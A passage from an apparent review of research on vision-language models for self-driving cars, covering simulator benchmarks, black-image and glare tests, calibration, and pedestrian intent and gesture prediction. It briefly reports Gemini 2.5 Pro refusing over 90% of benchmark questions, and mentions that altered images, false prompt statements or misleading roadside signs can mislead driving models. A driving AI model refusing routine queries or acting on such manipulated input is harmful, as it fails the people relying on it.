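Simulators are well suited to running hundreds of trials, but most closed-loop simulator tests use models that developers have trained for driving. Ramabadran and Mahns cite exceptions, including experiments in which a language model drives by writing program code, or keeps a memory of earlier drives and reflects on them. They also cite *Bench2Drive-VL* (Jia, 2026) as a test of small general-purpose models. Its code and annotated data are open, so other researchers can test their own models on it.

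*BENCH2ADVLM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses four driving-trained models to make the driving decisions: DriveLM, Dolphins, EM-VLM4AD and OmniDrive. Its results therefore don't show how well general-purpose models make those decisions. A simulated car can't carry out the text these four models produce, such as "keep going straight", so a second, general-purpose model translates it into numbers for steering, throttle and brake. The researchers tried two translators without any driving-specific training, LLaMA-3-8B, which handles only text, and LLaVA-1.5-13B, which also takes images.

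In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, the best combination was OmniDrive with LLaMA as the translator, choosing from a fixed list of commands. It completed 13% of 220 routes without a violation. With LLaVA as the translator, the same driving model completed 5%. LLaMA did better on this measure in all eight comparisons, although it received only a written description of the images and LLaVA received the images themselves. The choice of general-purpose model therefore made a large difference, and the low scores reflect errors by both the translator and the driving model. Both translators are small and old, so they are a poor guide to how Astra or Fable would perform in the same role.

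The form of the commands was again part of the problem. When Zhang and colleagues let DriveLM add a speed to its instruction, its success rate rose from 9.1% to 12.5%. They also tested the four driving-trained models on small robot cars that had to follow a lane on a miniature road layout. OmniDrive averaged 82% on one type of robot and 86% on the other, while Dolphins averaged 34% and 30%. Each robot carried out a command for half a second and then took a new picture, so it never drove as far on an old image as the Corolla did.

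Models trained for driving that produce a path directly can do much better in simulation. Hu and colleagues list a 58% success rate for AutoVLA on Bench2Drive, the benchmark that supplied the 220 routes. That is more than four times the best result with a translator in between, though a 42% failure rate is still high for a car.

Driving-trained models, however, are weak at following instructions. *Language2Drive* (2026) gives a model the same simulated situation twice, with a different instruction each time, and checks whether it carries out both. Among the systems tested, LMDrive completed 12% of its 384 runs as instructed and Qwen-Drive-1.0-4B completed 2%. Neither carried out both instructions in any of the 192 pairs. In *DrivingBench*, by contrast, the models learned about the car, the controls and the goal from a prompt of fewer than 600 words, and Astra eventually followed the instructions,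 including parking among the blue cones. No driving-trained model took part, so the test can't show whether one would have understood the task, or how much faster it would have completed the course.

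## Do the models decide from what the cameras show?

The models in the Corolla often misread the cones, but Astra could hardly have finished the course without using the camera images. Most research on driving models uses questions about traffic photographs instead, and a model can often answer those without using the image. For example, it doesn't need a photograph to say that a driver should slow down near a school in heavy rain. A high score on such questions is therefore weak evidence that a model bases its answers on what the image shows. Researchers get better evidence by changing the image or the question in a controlled way and checking whether the answer changes as it should.

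| What the researchers change | What a sound model should do |
|---|---|
| Remove the image or make it black | Say that it can't see the road or, if it has to choose, do no better than someone guessing from the question |
| Change only the weather in the image | Change the answers that depend on the weather, such as whether to switch on the headlights, and keep the rest |
| Damage the image with glare, blur or a dirty lens | Answer correctly if enough is still visible, and otherwise become less confident |
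| Reword the question or shuffle the answer options | Give the same answer |
| Negate the question | Give the opposite answer |

### Answers without a picture

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) introduced DriveBench, a set of 19,200 images and 20,498 questions. They tested 12 models in 17 settings: clean images, 15 kinds of damaged image, and no visible image. Ten were general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, and the other two, DriveLM and Dolphins, had been trained specifically for driving. All 12 are now more than two years old.

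In one task, the model has to say whether a particular car is going ahead, turning left or turning right. These are the shares of correct answers:

| | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 93.3% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
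| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

Four of the seven models did about as well with a black image as with a clean one. Scores for the other three, in the last three rows, fell sharply, which is closer to what should happen with a sound model. Guessing among three options would get about a third right. Phi-3 and the larger Qwen2-VL scored lower than that, so they probably declined to answer many questions, which is the right response to a black image even though it earns no credit.

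GPT-4o could score 59.5% without seeing anything partly because the question gives the car's position in the image and the camera it appears in. A car in the middle of the front camera's view is probably going ahead. In the data set that supplied the questions, "Going Ahead" was also the right answer to 78.6% of those about the camera car's own next move. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers, but apparently not completely. LLaVA-1.5 kept answering "Going Ahead" whatever the image showed, and its larger version still got exactly half the questions right. GPT-4o's 59% with a clean image is only nine points better than always giving the same answer.

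Written advice was even easier to produce without a usable image. A language model marked these answers out of 100, and GPT-4o's advice on what the car should do scored 75.8 with clean images and 73.2 with black ones. Advice such as "keep going, but more slowly" is reasonable on almost any street. But other results depended heavily on the image. Qwen2-VL 72B's score for predicting what would happen next fell from 49 to 6 when the image was black. DriveBench therefore shows that these models can often score well without images, but not that they ignore the images they are given.

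Some scoring methods make this harder to notice. DriveLM had mostly learned the expected phrasing, so it scored far above the other models on how closely answers matched the reference wording, but below GPT-4o when a language model judged the content. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), a paper on a newer driving model, criticises wording scores for the same reason and relies on multiple-choice questions and language-model judges.

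*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) repeated the blank-image test with six open general-purpose models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The full benchmark has 26,788 yes-or-no questions about 520 images. Without an image, the models often gave confident driving advice and at other times refused to answer. The paper describes this result in words rather than numbers, so DriveBench better shows the size of the effect. When the models had an image but answered wrongly, their explanations tended to consist of general safety rules and invented details, such as a wet road in a dry scene.

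Larger and newer models have the same weakness, at least outside driving. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models about images without attaching them. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. On six general and medical benchmarks, four frontier models kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy without images. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, it did worse than when they let it assume there was one.

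These models are about a year old, and Asadi and colleagues didn't use driving questions, but their results make it unsafe to assume that the DriveBench problem disappeared with GPT-4o. A missing image is the easier case, because ordinary software in a car can detect that a camera has stopped sending images. A camera with its lens half covered in mud still sends them, so the model has to recognise that the images don't show enough.

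### A path without a picture

Researchers can remove the camera image from a driving-trained model's input and check whether its planned path changes. He, Lu and colleagues did this with Impromptu-VLA, a 3-billion-parameter model, in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026). They removed the front-camera image but kept the text input, which described the car's current state and its movement over the past three seconds.

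When the model lost its entire view of the road, the average distance between its path and the human driver's on recorded drives rose from 31.1 to 33.3 centimetres, or 7.1%. It could still take the shortcut that Guan and colleagues warn about, which is to continue the car's recent movement.

He and colleagues also ran the model in closed-loop simulations of dangerous situations, where removing the image cut its safety score by 14.6%. They conclude that closed-loop driving depends more on vision than open-loop scores suggest. That is plausible, but the model drove badly even with a clean image, crashing in 76.6% of the scenarios, compared with 79.3% without an image. A very coarse image lowered the safety score by 31.5%, more than twice as much as removing the image did, and shuffling blocks of the image's internal representation raised it by 8%.

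The model did use the image in some situations. In one scenario with a stationary vehicle in its path, it slowed down with the image and carried on without it. He and colleagues tested only this one small model, so their figures can't be assumed to apply to Alpamayo or a robotaxi.

### Same accuracy, opposite habits

Even when a model has a clear image, its overall accuracy can hide a bias toward answering yes or no. Gangisetty and colleagues measure this bias with the affirmation gap, which is the accuracy on questions whose right answer is yes minus the accuracy on questions whose right answer is no. A model that always says yes has a gap of +100 points and one that always says no has a gap of −100, but both have an overall accuracy of 50% if half the right answers are yes.

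These are four of the six models on questions about driving in bad weather:

| Model | Overall accuracy | When the answer is yes | When the answer is no | Affirmation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7% | 67.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7% | 43.8% | 85.8% | −42.0 |
| InternVL3 8B | 75.8% | 85.8% | 67.4% | +18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2% | 72.8% | 79.0% | −6.2 |

PaliGemma and SmolVLM have the same overall accuracy, but SmolVLM misses more than half of the cases where the correct answer is yes. If the question is whether there is a hazard ahead, SmolVLM would miss hazards, while InternVL3, which tends to answer yes, would raise false alarms. If the question is whether it is safe to overtake, InternVL3 would be the more dangerous model because it would approve unsafe overtaking, while SmolVLM would reject overtaking that is safe.

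A developer who knows about such a bias can partly correct it, for example by requiring a higher probability before accepting a yes. But the same correction may not work for other questions. On a set of questions about junctions, InternVL3's gap was −2.5 points instead of +18.4, and SmolVLM's was only −3.2.

### Changing the weather

Gangisetty and colleagues also generated foggy, rainy and snowy versions of clear-weather photographs. On average, the six models changed their answers in 29% of the comparisons. Moondream, which has 2 billion parameters, changed its answers least often, at 13%, and PaliGemma most often, at 39%.

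The researchers interpret these low figures as a sign of weak grounding, but the measure counts every changed answer, right or wrong. Many answers should stay the same, because fog, for example, doesn't remove a junction. A model that chose between two answers at random would change its answer half the time and appear more sensitive than all six models. PaliGemma changed its answers most often, yet three of the others were more accurate overall.

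The evidence against Moondream is stronger. It got 80% of the questions right on night scenes but 37% on clear days, when drivers don't need headlights or extra caution and the right answer is more often no. All six models did better at night than on clear days, and Gangisetty and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate darkness with yes. This explanation fits Moondream but not SmolVLM, which has a strong tendency to answer no and still did ten percentage points better at night.

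### Rewording, negating and shuffling

When the researchers reworded the weather questions without changing their meaning, the six models usually gave the same answer, with consistency between 79 and 87%. On negated questions, five of the six scored between 37 and 52%, about chance or worse, while Qwen2.5-VL scored 73%. On a separate set of questions about the positions and movements of road users at junctions, Qwen2.5-VL's score on negated questions fell to 57%, and consistency under simple rewording was only 55 to 61% across all six models.

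Developers can avoid negated questions when they write the prompts for a driving system, but many road signs depend on a "no" or an "except". A test with yes-or-no questions doesn't show how well a model reads signs, but the failures give developers a reason to check. Qwen2.5-VL is no larger than some of the models that failed, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Current frontier models may handle negation much better.

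Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs*, wrote roughly 2,700 questions on driving videos, each with four answer options. They shuffled the options between rounds and gave a model credit only if it picked the right one every time. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 76% in a single round to 66% under this rule, and CogVLM, an older open model, fell from 53% to 29%.

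Most of this drop comes from lucky guesses. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest among four options, it will get k + (1 − k)/4 of them right in a single round. GPT-4o's 76% corresponds to a k of about 68%, close to its score under the stricter rule. Chang and colleagues put the effect of option order alone at roughly one percentage point. An ordinary multiple-choice score can therefore overstate what a model knows by eight points or more, even if the model isn't especially inconsistent.

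The researchers then hid the image each question was about and gave the models only the five seconds of video before it. Under the stricter rule, GPT-4o answered 59% correctly about the scene one second ahead, 41% at four seconds and 32% at twelve. Some of that decline is unavoidable because nobody knows what a street will look like in twelve seconds. But LLaVA-Video, an open model trained on video, started lower, at 54%, and still got 43% right at twelve seconds. GPT-4o was good at describing the present scene, but that evidently didn't make it the best at predicting the next one. Chang and colleagues improved a model's predictions by training it to describe future frames from past ones, so training can reduce this weakness. They didn't test any of today's frontier models.

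### Damaged images and false confidence

If a model keeps its score when the image gets worse, it may be robust, or it may not have been using the image much. In DriveBench, damaged images lowered the human score for judging what the car would do next from 69.5 to 54.1. GPT-4o's score fell only slightly, from 45.4 to 44.3, but it rose to 50.0 when the image was black, which robust vision can't explain.

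When Xie and colleagues asked what was wrong with a damaged image, the general-purpose models answered correctly 28 to 52% of the time on average. When a question about the scene mentioned the damage, some models gave the more cautious answer that they couldn't tell what a car was doing. They rarely did so without that prompt. A developer could add a separate question about image quality, though each extra answer takes time.

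A car can cope with a model that is sometimes wrong if the model's confidence shows when to distrust it. This requires calibration, which means that stated confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence. If 90 are right, it is well calibrated. If only 60 are right, its calibration error is 30 percentage points. For answers at different confidence levels, researchers sort them into groups and calculate

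ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total number, and ECE stands for expected calibration error.

In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) measured this error under glare, fog, motion blur and partly blocked lenses. They tested three general-purpose models (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma4-E4B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B) and two trained for driving (DriveFusionQA-4B and Alpamayo 1.5). The researchers chose models with 10 billion parameters or fewer so that they could plausibly run in a car.

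On questions about objects around the car, glare cut Qwen3.5's accuracy from 42.1% to 29.5% and raised its calibration error from 49.5 to 63.4 points. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, which is about 92% on clean images and 93% with glare. It would then have been about as confident with glare, even though it got many more answers wrong. Gemma4's figures follow the same pattern. Alpamayo did better, with accuracy falling from 50.0% on clean images to 45.1% with glare and calibration error rising from 19.1 to 21.9 points.

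Alpamayo's advantage didn't carry over to questions from French driving theory tests, where it had the lowest accuracy and the largest calibration error of the five models on clean images. Damaging the images hardly affected any model's accuracy on this test, possibly because the questions draw on knowledge of the rules as well as the picture.

Good calibration isn't enough either. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on half the days, is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding whether to take an umbrella. DriveFusionQA had the smallest calibration error on the theory test, but when Mammen and colleagues computed an uncertainty score from its outputs, the score separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. A car couldn't use that score to decide when to slow down or ask for help.

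The researchers also tried a method that highlights the image regions most relevant to the model. It raised Alpamayo's accuracy on the theory test by 7.4 points with clean images but made its confidence less reliable. The method usually added less than a second per question, but sometimes up to three. Even one extra second would exceed the 0.8-second deadline in the kerb example.

A monitor that tries to detect bad images by looking only for large changes in a model's internal state could miss some that affect the model's output. In *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, a study of CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, some kinds of image damage changed the hazard score a lot while the internal representation of the image changed fairly little.

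Training on driving data doesn't automatically make a model more robust. *AUTOTRUST* (Xing, Hua and colleagues, 2024) compared four driving-trained models with two general-purpose ones, GPT-4o-mini and LLaVA-v1.6, on more than 18,000 questions, including some about accidents, bad weather and night scenes. The general-purpose models did better both overall and in difficult conditions. The driving-trained models were early ones with narrow training data, so this result is only weak evidence about newer models such as Alpamayo.

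Xing and colleagues also found that people can deliberately mislead both kinds of model with altered images or false statements in the prompt. Smaller models were easier to mislead, which is a problem because developers shrink models to fit them into cars. Tests with accidental glare and blur don't cover these attacks, and a misleading roadside sign could be harder to detect than a dirty lens.

### Seeing well and deciding well

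A model could see the road correctly and still choose the wrong action. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive-P2D*, wrote 6,650 questions that lead from objects to the whole scene and then to a decision. Experienced human drivers supplied the right answers. GPT-4.1 had the best average score:

| Task | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the object that matters most | 67% | 63% | 68% |
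| Describe the state of an object | 74% | 74% | 68% |
| Recognise weather and light | 93% | 77% | 77% |
| Spot special conditions, such as roadworks | 46% | 26% | 38% |
| Choose the best action | 57% | 49% | 55% |
| Judge whether a given action is safe | 52% | 55% | 38% |

All three models were better at identifying objects than at choosing actions. For two sizes of Qwen, the correlations between tasks were mostly between −0.2 and 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This suggests that good perception did not reliably lead to good decisions.

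That doesn't prove that the models ignore the camera images. If slowing down is the right choice in many scenes, a model can choose well without identifying the hazard. Single right-or-wrong answers are also noisy, which makes any real connection between identifying the hazard and choosing well look weaker.

Tang and colleagues test this more directly with 60 pairs of scenes that look very similar. If a model picks the right action 60% of the time and its errors are independent, it should get both scenes in a pair right about 36% of the time. Almost all the models did worse than this calculation predicts, which would make sense if they respond to the general look of a scene and miss the detail that matters. The evidence is limited because there are only 60 pairs, and the shortfall was clearest for small models.

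The junction questions in Gangisetty and colleagues' study gave a similar result. InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL both scored 87% on recognising what was visible, but InternVL3 answered 81% of the hazard questions correctly and Qwen2.5-VL only 57%. An engineer who tested only perception would have had no reason to prefer either model.

The leading models made better decisions in Drive-P2D's high-risk scenes than in the full set, which suggests that more obvious danger helps. But the questions use single images and have no deadline, so they don't test how a model would handle the seconds before a crash.

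### Scores close to human

Some models come close to human scores on questions about driving scenes. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz, 2026) tested more than 25 general-purpose models on over 2,600 scenarios, each a short sequence of images. The best model, Qwen-VL-Max, got 57% of the answers right, which is within the range of 54 to 65% for the eight human participants.

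These people could presumably drive, so their score of 54% reflects the test more than their driving ability. Most of the seven questions are about the car carrying the camera, such as whether it is accelerating, turning or driving fast. A driver feels acceleration and a car measures it with sensors, so neither has to work it out from a few small pictures. The answer key also came from written captions, which may contain mistakes. The human results need checking too, because two participants have identical scores in every category, although one saw still images and the other saw animations.

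The scores on individual questions are more informative than the average. Brusnicki and colleagues report these as F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms and equal 1 for a perfect result. Most models scored above 0.75 on traffic lights, but none scored above 0.25 on acceleration or 0.33 on direction. The humans scored 0.27 to 0.40 on acceleration and up to 0.58 on direction. The humans also struggled to recognise movement from images in this format, but the models did worse.

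The models also scored higher with images one second apart (59% on average) than with images 0.2 seconds apart (51%). Changes are easier to see in widely spaced images, but a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in one second. Brusnicki and colleagues left out Gemini 2.5 Pro because it refused to answer more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4o often answered that none of the options applied. The newest Claude models tested were from the Claude 4 generation, so the results don't show what current frontier models can do.

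*Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?* (2026) includes more recent models. GPT-5.5 scored 80.1% overall, Gemini 3 Pro 78.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 75.9%, compared with 88.5% for humans. Movement was again the weak point. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 65% of the questions about how objects were moving and 61% of those that required tracking them, compared with 80% and 90% for humans. But on planning questions it scored 94%, close to the 96% that humans scored.

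GPT-4o's results suggest that those planning questions are a poor test of whether a model decides from what it sees. It got only 46% of the object-movement questions right but scored 97% on planning, higher than GPT-5.5 and the humans. Either the right plan rarely depended on how other objects were moving, or the model could often infer the plan from the wording of the question and the options. Repeating the planning questions with black images would help tell which explanation is right.

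## Can they tell what other road users intend better than conventional software?

In tests so far, general-purpose models were weak at judging how objects move, but advocates expect vision-language models to interpret people better than conventional software does. Both can be true, because a model may recognise that a man is waiting for a gap in the traffic without being able to tell how fast he is walking.

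Conventional software has misjudged people. *GLANCE-LT* (Vinkestijn and You, 2026) describes how a test car hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but recognised the coming collision only 1.2 seconds before it. This failure by an early system doesn't show that a language model would have done better. Showing that would require tests in which both kinds of software predict what the same people will do.

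### From tracks to possible paths

In a conventional system, the perception module reports each road user's position many times a second, and software links these positions into a track that also gives speed and direction. The simplest predictor assumes that both will stay the same, so it places someone walking at 1.4 m/s 2.8 metres further on in two seconds. A trained network usually predicts better because it also uses the map and the tracks of other road users, and can learn, for example, that people slow down at kerbs.

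Nobody can know for certain what a person will do next, so the network outputs several paths with a probability for each. For a woman standing at the kerb, these might be 70% for staying and 30% for crossing. Researchers then measure how far a predicted path lies from the real one:

ADE = (1/T) Σ |p̂ₜ − pₜ|

where p̂ₜ is the predicted position at time step t, pₜ is the actual position, T is the number of steps, and ADE stands for average displacement error. When a predictor offers several paths, researchers often count only the one closest to what happened.

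That way of scoring can hide a misread intention. If the woman crosses and one of the predicted paths has her crossing, the predictor scores well whether it gave that path a probability of 90% or 2%. A planning module would brake at 90% but might drive on at 2%. Some benchmarks therefore score the probabilities too.

Conventional predictors are good at forecasting movement. They work in metres and seconds, follow dozens of road users at once and update quickly. But if their input consists only of positions and speeds, they can't take account of a wave, a glance or a police officer's raised hand.

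Developers can, however, add such cues without a language model. *Gesture Matters* (2026) describes software that extracts a pedestrian's skeleton from video and sorts the movements into four classes of gesture. *ACIT* (2025) presents a trained predictor that, in two hand-picked examples, correctly judged which hesitating pedestrian would cross and which wouldn't, where an older predictor got both wrong. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger result. A small network, given structured features describing attention, position, situation and interaction, beat recent vision-language models on a benchmark called PSI 1.0.

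### Will the pedestrian cross?

Most direct comparisons use a simpler task than predicting a path. The software must predict from a short video whether a particular pedestrian will cross. These comparisons often use PIE, a data set with more than six hours of dashcam video from Toronto, or JAAD, which has 346 short clips from North America and Europe.

Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang (2025), in *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models*, tested GPT-4V and three smaller models on both data sets and a third, FU-PIP. In *Seeing Beyond Frames*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) gave JAAD clips to Gemini 2.5 Pro and called their method BF-PIP. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models*, used clips of what people saw in virtual reality as they walked among automated shuttles.

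These are the shares of correct answers for the best general-purpose model and the best conventional predictor in each comparison:

| Study | Clips | How far ahead | General-purpose model | Trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azarmi and colleagues | PIE | 0.5 s | 81% | 91% |
| Azarmi and colleagues | JAAD | 0.5 s | 74% | 70% |
| Azarmi and colleagues | FU-PIP | 0.5 s | 74% | 73% |
| Zambare and colleagues | JAAD | 1 s | 73% | 70% |
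| Li and colleagues | Virtual reality | 1 s | 63% | 73% |

The general-purpose models lead in three rows, but only slightly. FU-PIP's test set has 94 pedestrians, so a lead of one percentage point is about one pedestrian. On PIE, which has 719, GPT-4V only tied with the weakest of seven trained predictors. Azarmi and colleagues nevertheless write that the larger language models "consistently outperform" conventional ones.

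Accuracy also hides which mistakes a predictor makes. Precision is the share of predicted crossings that really happen, and recall is the share of real crossings that the predictor catches. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Gemini had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.69, which gives an F1 of 0.80 (F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high). When it predicted a crossing it was nearly always right, but it missed almost a third of the people who crossed. PIT-Block, a trained predictor with a similar F1 of 0.81, missed only 7% of them but raised far more false alarms. PIT-Block's mistakes are preferable for deciding when to ease off the accelerator, but its false alarms would be a serious problem for hard braking.

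Gemini's precision and recall are consistent with its 73% accuracy only if about 80% of the pedestrians in the test crossed. A program that always answered "crossing" would then have been right about 80% of the time, more often than Gemini. The trained predictors' figures imply that a little under two-thirds crossed, so they were apparently tested on a different mix of pedestrians, and the three-point lead means little.

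Azarmi and colleagues also probably compared models on tasks of different difficulty. Their language models predicted half a second ahead, but several of their JAAD scores for trained predictors are identical to those Zambare and colleagues list for predicting one second ahead, which is harder. The results for the four language models are also strangely regular. In all 12 combinations of model and data set, precision is exactly 0.02 above F1 and recall is exactly 0.01 below it. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce that pattern, so these results are weak evidence in either direction.

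### The driver's foot gives the answer away

Much of the improvement in these studies came from information about the car. When Azarmi and colleagues asked GPT-4V a plain question about the pedestrian in the red box, it got 54% right on the clips they used to tune the prompts. Telling it to look at posture and body orientation raised this to 62%. Adding how the car's speed had changed over a stated number of seconds, which they call a time-conscious prompt, raised it to 72%. They report a gain of up to 19.8% from speed information and time-conscious prompts in their abstract, but 12.5% in their conclusion.

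Gemini's accuracy also rose, from 64% to 73%, when it was told whether the car was speeding up, slowing down or holding its speed.

In recorded clips, the car's speed helps predict what a pedestrian will do partly because a human was driving and may already have braked for the pedestrian. A self-driving car that uses a model to decide whether to slow down has not braked yet, so its speed can't provide that clue. Many conventional predictors also receive the car's speed, so scores on recorded clips probably overstate how well both they and vision-language models would predict intent in a self-driving car.

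### An answer that arrives after the crossing

Neither Azarmi and colleagues nor Zambare and colleagues report response times, which matter because a prediction of what someone will do in half a second is useful only if it arrives before then.

Li and colleagues measured response time. Their most accurate untrained model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, took 0.33 seconds per clip when it answered directly. When they prompted it to reason step by step, it took 2.3 to 3.8 seconds to predict what would happen within one second, and its accuracy fell from 63% to 57–59%. In one example, the model's output described a shuttle as moving and already past the pedestrian, although the shuttle had stopped in front of the pedestrian.

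Training changed the result far more than reasoning did. After training on the virtual-reality clips, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 78% in 0.12 seconds, and a smaller model designed for first-person video reached 79% in 0.007 seconds. Both beat the conventional predictor's 73%. So a model that has learned from large amounts of text and video can be a good starting point for a predictor, even if it predicts poorly as released. However, the clips show the pedestrian's view, which a car doesn't have. The crossing studies also cover only pedestrians, so they don't show how well models predict what other drivers intend, let alone what an excavator operator in a mine intends.

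### Three or four seconds ahead

Language models may be more useful for earlier predictions, when a pedestrian's movement doesn't yet reveal much. Vinkestijn and You compared people in PIE who later crossed with people who didn't. Four seconds before the event, the crossers were only slightly more likely to be moving towards the road (38%, compared with 30% of the others), but 73% of them had their head turned to the road, compared with 37% of the others.

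The researchers then ran the fairest of these comparisons. They trained every predictor on PIE clips and gave each one the same 16 frames, about half a second of video. The language model among them was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model whose prompt listed seven cues, such as gaze, waiting at the kerb and the traffic light. TrEP and PVIM are conventional predictors that work mainly from the pedestrian's position and the car's speed. The scores are AUC values. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen pedestrian who crosses gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one who doesn't, so chance is 0.5.

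| | PIE, 3 s | PIE, 4 s | JAAD, 3 s | JAAD, 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrEP | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| PVIM | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Language model | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Language model and TrEP combined | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

On PIE, both conventional predictors beat the language model, and combining the language model with TrEP gave the best result. On JAAD, which none of them had trained on, the conventional predictors fell to about chance and the language model stayed somewhat above it. This only weakly supports the argument that language models cope better with unfamiliar streets, because the JAAD test at four seconds has 59 examples, about 20 of them pedestrians who crossed, so a score of 0.63 could be partly luck. Even if it isn't, a score that low would be a poor basis for driving.

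The language model may also not have relied much on glances. With the car's speed as the only cue in the prompt, it scored 0.75 at four seconds on PIE, close to the 0.78 it scored with all seven cues. Removing the head-and-gaze cue didn't lower the score, though heads were still visible in the images. With head and gaze as the only cue, the model scored 0.72, compared with 0.60 without any cues. So glances are informative, but most of that information overlaps with other cues, including the car's speed, which reflects what the human driver was already doing.

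A slow model is more useful when it predicts further ahead, because a warning four seconds before a crossing still helps if it takes a second to compute. Replacing the 32-billion-parameter model with one a quarter of the size made little difference to the combined predictor, so the car might not need a very powerful computer.

### Waves, nods and traffic officers

People explicitly signal to drivers in only 2.7% of road crossings, according to a figure cited in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer, 2025). A predictor that ignores gestures can therefore have an excellent average score and still fail whenever an officer is directing traffic.

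Bossen and colleagues filmed one actor in front of a white wall, from one to two metres away, making eight gestures, including "stop", "reverse" and "follow". Three small open models classified the footage, eight frames at a time, into one of nine meanings. Their F1 scores were 0.14, 0.17 and 0.39, compared with 0.70 for human experts.

Two of the three models hardly distinguished between the gestures. Qwen2 answered "stop" for 56 of the 62 segments, and VideoLLaMA2 answered "hail", as if someone were calling a taxi, for 53. VideoLLaMA3, the best of the three, confused "reverse" with "stop", a mistake that would keep a car in place when someone needs it to back away. One of the experts also wrote that the "reverse" gesture looked almost like a signal to stop or slow down. The experts knew the whole video and its name when they described a segment, so their score of 0.70 is not a reliable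 measure of what a driver would understand from a quarter of a second of movement.

A larger model does much better at naming gestures, at least in posed photographs. In *SafeGesture*, Kim, Afroogh and Jiao (2026) gave GPT-4o still images of six hand gestures and described a setting for each, such as a lane with moving traffic or a hospital ward. GPT-4o named 98.4% of the gestures correctly but chose the right safety response only 53.3% of the time, and 47.7% of the time when the person was standing in a lane with moving traffic. Replacing the image with the gesture's name raised the overall score only to 56.2%, so recognising the gesture was not the main difficulty.

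A rule that ignores the image and always gives the most common right answer for each setting would score 58.3%. GPT-4o scored lower, but the test has only 48 combinations of gesture and setting, too few to conclude that it is worse than this rule. The researchers and their colleagues decided the right answers among themselves and had no human score for comparison. In their answer key, a raised thumb beside a moving crane calls for a warning, but reasonable people could disagree.

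GPT-4o struggles even to recognise gestures in footage of real streets. For *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition*, Tran, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave it frames from all 23 JAAD clips in which somebody gestures to the car. It missed the gesture or judged it unclear in 21 of them. Most of these gestures were small and quick, such as a hand raised at waist height, a nod, or a wave with a shopping bag in the same hand. The researcher who checked the clips couldn't find one of the labelled nods either, even after watching repeatedly. GPT-4o also reported a gesture to the car or was unsure in 26 of 46 clips that had none, often because somebody was looking at the car or walking in front of it.

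None of these gesture studies measures how well a model obeys a real traffic officer. Bossen and colleagues filmed police directing cars around a bike race, but published those 18 videos without labels or scores. The models tested are also all at least a generation behind today's best. A current frontier model may well do better on every one of these tests, but it would still have to respond before the officer's next gesture.

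### Naming an intention and predicting a position

To choose between braking and slowing down, a car's planning module needs a prediction of where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. Recognizing that she wants to cross is not enough, because she might wait for the car to pass. A pedestrian who doesn't intend to cross might also step into the road to avoid a puddle.

A model can be good at either judging what road users intend or predicting where they will be, and bad at the other. In *Thinking Ahead*, Gong, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave general-purpose models three seconds of video and asked about the next few seconds. One set of questions was about the nearest pedestrian's intention, and another was about where the nearest pedestrian or cyclist would be, relative to the car, after three seconds.

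| Model | Intention | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 38% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 20% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B after training on such questions | 29% | 38% |

The small Qwen2.5 model was the best at naming intentions and among the worst at predicting positions. Training the Qwen3 model raised its position score about tenfold but its intention score by less than half. Judging by the percentages, there were only 69 questions about intention and 81 about position, so only large gaps between models matter, such as the one between 38% and 4%.

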